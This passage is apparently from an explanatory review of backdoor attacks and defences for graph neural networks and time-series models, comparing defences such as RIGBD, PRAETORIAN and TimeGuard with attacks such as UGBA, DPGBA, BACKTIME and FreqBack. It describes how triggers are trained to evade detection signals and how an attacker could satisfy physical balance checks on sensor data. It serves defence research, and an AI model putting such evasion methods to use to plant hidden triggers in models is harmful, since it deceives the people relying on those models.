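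Yang and colleagues think RIGBD is sensitive to the strength of the attack. In one test, reducing the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and changing a pruning threshold raised UGBA's success rate from 0.4% to 92.4%. But the number of poisoned nodes cannot explain every disagreement. Both groups poisoned 565 nodes in OGB-arxiv, yet under RIGBD, DPGBA succeeded on 61% of triggered nodes in one test and none in the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that densely connected triggers can keep working after losing some of their links. In a separate comparison on OGB-arxiv by Ding and colleagues, RIGBD stopped UGBA and DPGBA, but GTA still had a 54% success rate.

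The rival defence, PRAETORIAN, starts from the idea that a trigger must influence the node it is attached to. An attacker can use a few very influential nodes or many that work together, so the defence calculates two scores:

- **External influence:** how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when the defender hides that node's features.
- **Internal correlation:** how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct a node's hidden features from its surroundings. Trigger nodes often follow a pattern that is easy to memorise, so a low error is suspicious here, whereas the earlier outlier detector looked for a high one.

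On OGB-arxiv, the influence score alone missed UGBA and DPGBA, which kept attack success rates above 92%, and the correlation score alone missed GTA, which kept a rate of 96%. Using both scores together reduced the success rates of all three attacks to 0.05% or less.

PRAETORIAN flags nodes only if at least five high-scoring nodes share a label. This makes it more useful than RIGBD for deciding whether an attack took place. Across five runs on each clean graph, it flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr and an average of 2.2 in PubMed and 3.2 in OGB-arxiv.

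Yang and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. One attack weakened both signals by using a single trigger node and poisoning only nodes that already belonged to the target class. It still succeeded on up to 18.1% of triggered nodes after the defence, compared with 53.7% before. Another attack added random noise to larger triggers and poisoned more nodes. Some versions kept a success rate of at least 80% on Cora, but they inserted many noisy nodes, which an outlier detector might find. The tests did not include SPEAR, so PRAETORIAN's performance against triggers that add no nodes is unknown.

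### How long each signal lasted

Tests based on similarity across single links, normal feature values and sensitivity to missing links each became unreliable within about two years. Each time, an attacker either trained the trigger to pass the test or changed something the test did not measure. The same few researchers at Pennsylvania State University wrote the UGBA, DPGBA and RIGBD papers, so this happened quickly partly because one group was responding to its own work. The disagreements over RIGBD suggest that a signal can seem stronger in its inventors' experiments than in later ones.

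Researchers have kept finding new signals of graph backdoors. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* ignores node features and looks for rare or unusually dense patterns of links. Older signals can also regain some value, because an attack that passes one test may fail another. Pan and Chen found that pruning links between dissimilar nodes, which did nothing against UGBA on PubMed, cut DPGBA's success rate there from 99% to 41%, though Zhang and colleagues had found a much smaller effect. The most promising defences therefore combine several signals, but the attacks in these studies were mostly designed to evade only one or two of them.

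There is also some evidence that making an attack stealthier makes it less effective. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) studied attacks on models that classify whole graphs. Keeping the true labels made the poisoned graphs less anomalous, but it also made earlier attacks much less successful.

### Triggers in time series

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, address the number of features more directly. They argue that a trigger is harder to hide in a time series than in an image because a series usually contains fewer values and may have only one channel (one quantity measured over time), which makes a fixed pattern easier to notice. They also found that models did not easily learn simple triggers, because the genuine signal tended to obscure them.

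They overcame both problems by training a trigger generator and a classifier together. The generator produces a different change for each series, and the classifier learns to associate these changes with the target class. The attack alters 10% of the training samples and changes each reading by at most 10% of the signal's range. For example, if a heart-rate recording varies between 60 and 160 beats per minute, each reading could change by up to 10 beats per minute.

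Because the changes differ, a defender cannot find them by counting repeated patterns. Having fewer values made the attack harder to design, but Jiang and colleagues report that it worked on both single-channel and multichannel series and resisted the defences they considered. A single generator trained on many kinds of series succeeded about 70% of the time.

A high poisoning rate may make an attack easier to detect by inspecting the training data. At 10%, a few dozen random samples will almost certainly include an altered one, but a person may not recognise it. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who cannot access the original training data and instead uses a substitute dataset, built from unrelated series, to plant the backdoor in the model. Inspecting the original data would not reveal this attack.

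Forecasting models, like trajectory predictors, have no classes for Neural Cleanse to search through. *BACKTIME* (2024) plants backdoors in models that forecast several related quantities at once. It creates the trigger with a graph neural network that uses the relations between these quantities. The attack was effective on five real datasets. According to *BadTime* (2025), which extends such attacks to long-range forecasts, *BACKTIME* covered at most 12 future steps.

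Later work also uses the frequency domain, which represents a series as a sum of slow and fast waves. A trigger can then be a small change to certain waves, spread over many readings, instead of a visible spike. FreqBack is one such attack. *BadTime* describes E2ABL, a defence that adds a second output to a classifier to detect possible backdoors and correct poisoned labels, and that is particularly suited to frequency-based attacks.

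*TimeGuard* (2026) adapts FreqBack to forecasting and tests a defence against the adapted attack, BackTime and a fixed random trigger. The adapted FreqBack learns one trigger for all poisoned samples. Averaging many samples could help a defender find this trigger, because it cancels much of their natural variation but not a shape that they share. Averaging would help less against BackTime, whose triggers vary from sample to sample.

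### Checking sensors against physical laws

When several sensors measure one system, physical laws provide a stricter check than homophily. In an electricity grid, the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. If one line carries 100 megawatts in and two others carry 60 and 40 out, a trigger that adds 4 megawatts to the first reading breaks this balance.

An attacker can restore the balance by also adding 4 megawatts to one of the outgoing readings. Suppose the readings *z* must satisfy *Az* = 0. If the attacker adds a change *a*, the altered readings pass the check whenever *Aa* = 0. With 20 readings and five independent equations, the attacker can still choose 15 of the changes freely. A generator could be trained with a penalty for violating the equations, just as UGBA was trained with a penalty for violating homophily. These limits follow from the equations, not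 from a backdoor experiment.

The check would still make some attacks harder. An attacker who edits a training file can change every reading in it, but using the trigger later may require tampering with several meters at once. The check can't be used on a series with only one channel, because there is no other reading to balance against. Meters also have errors, so the defender must allow some imbalance, and a trigger within that allowance would pass.
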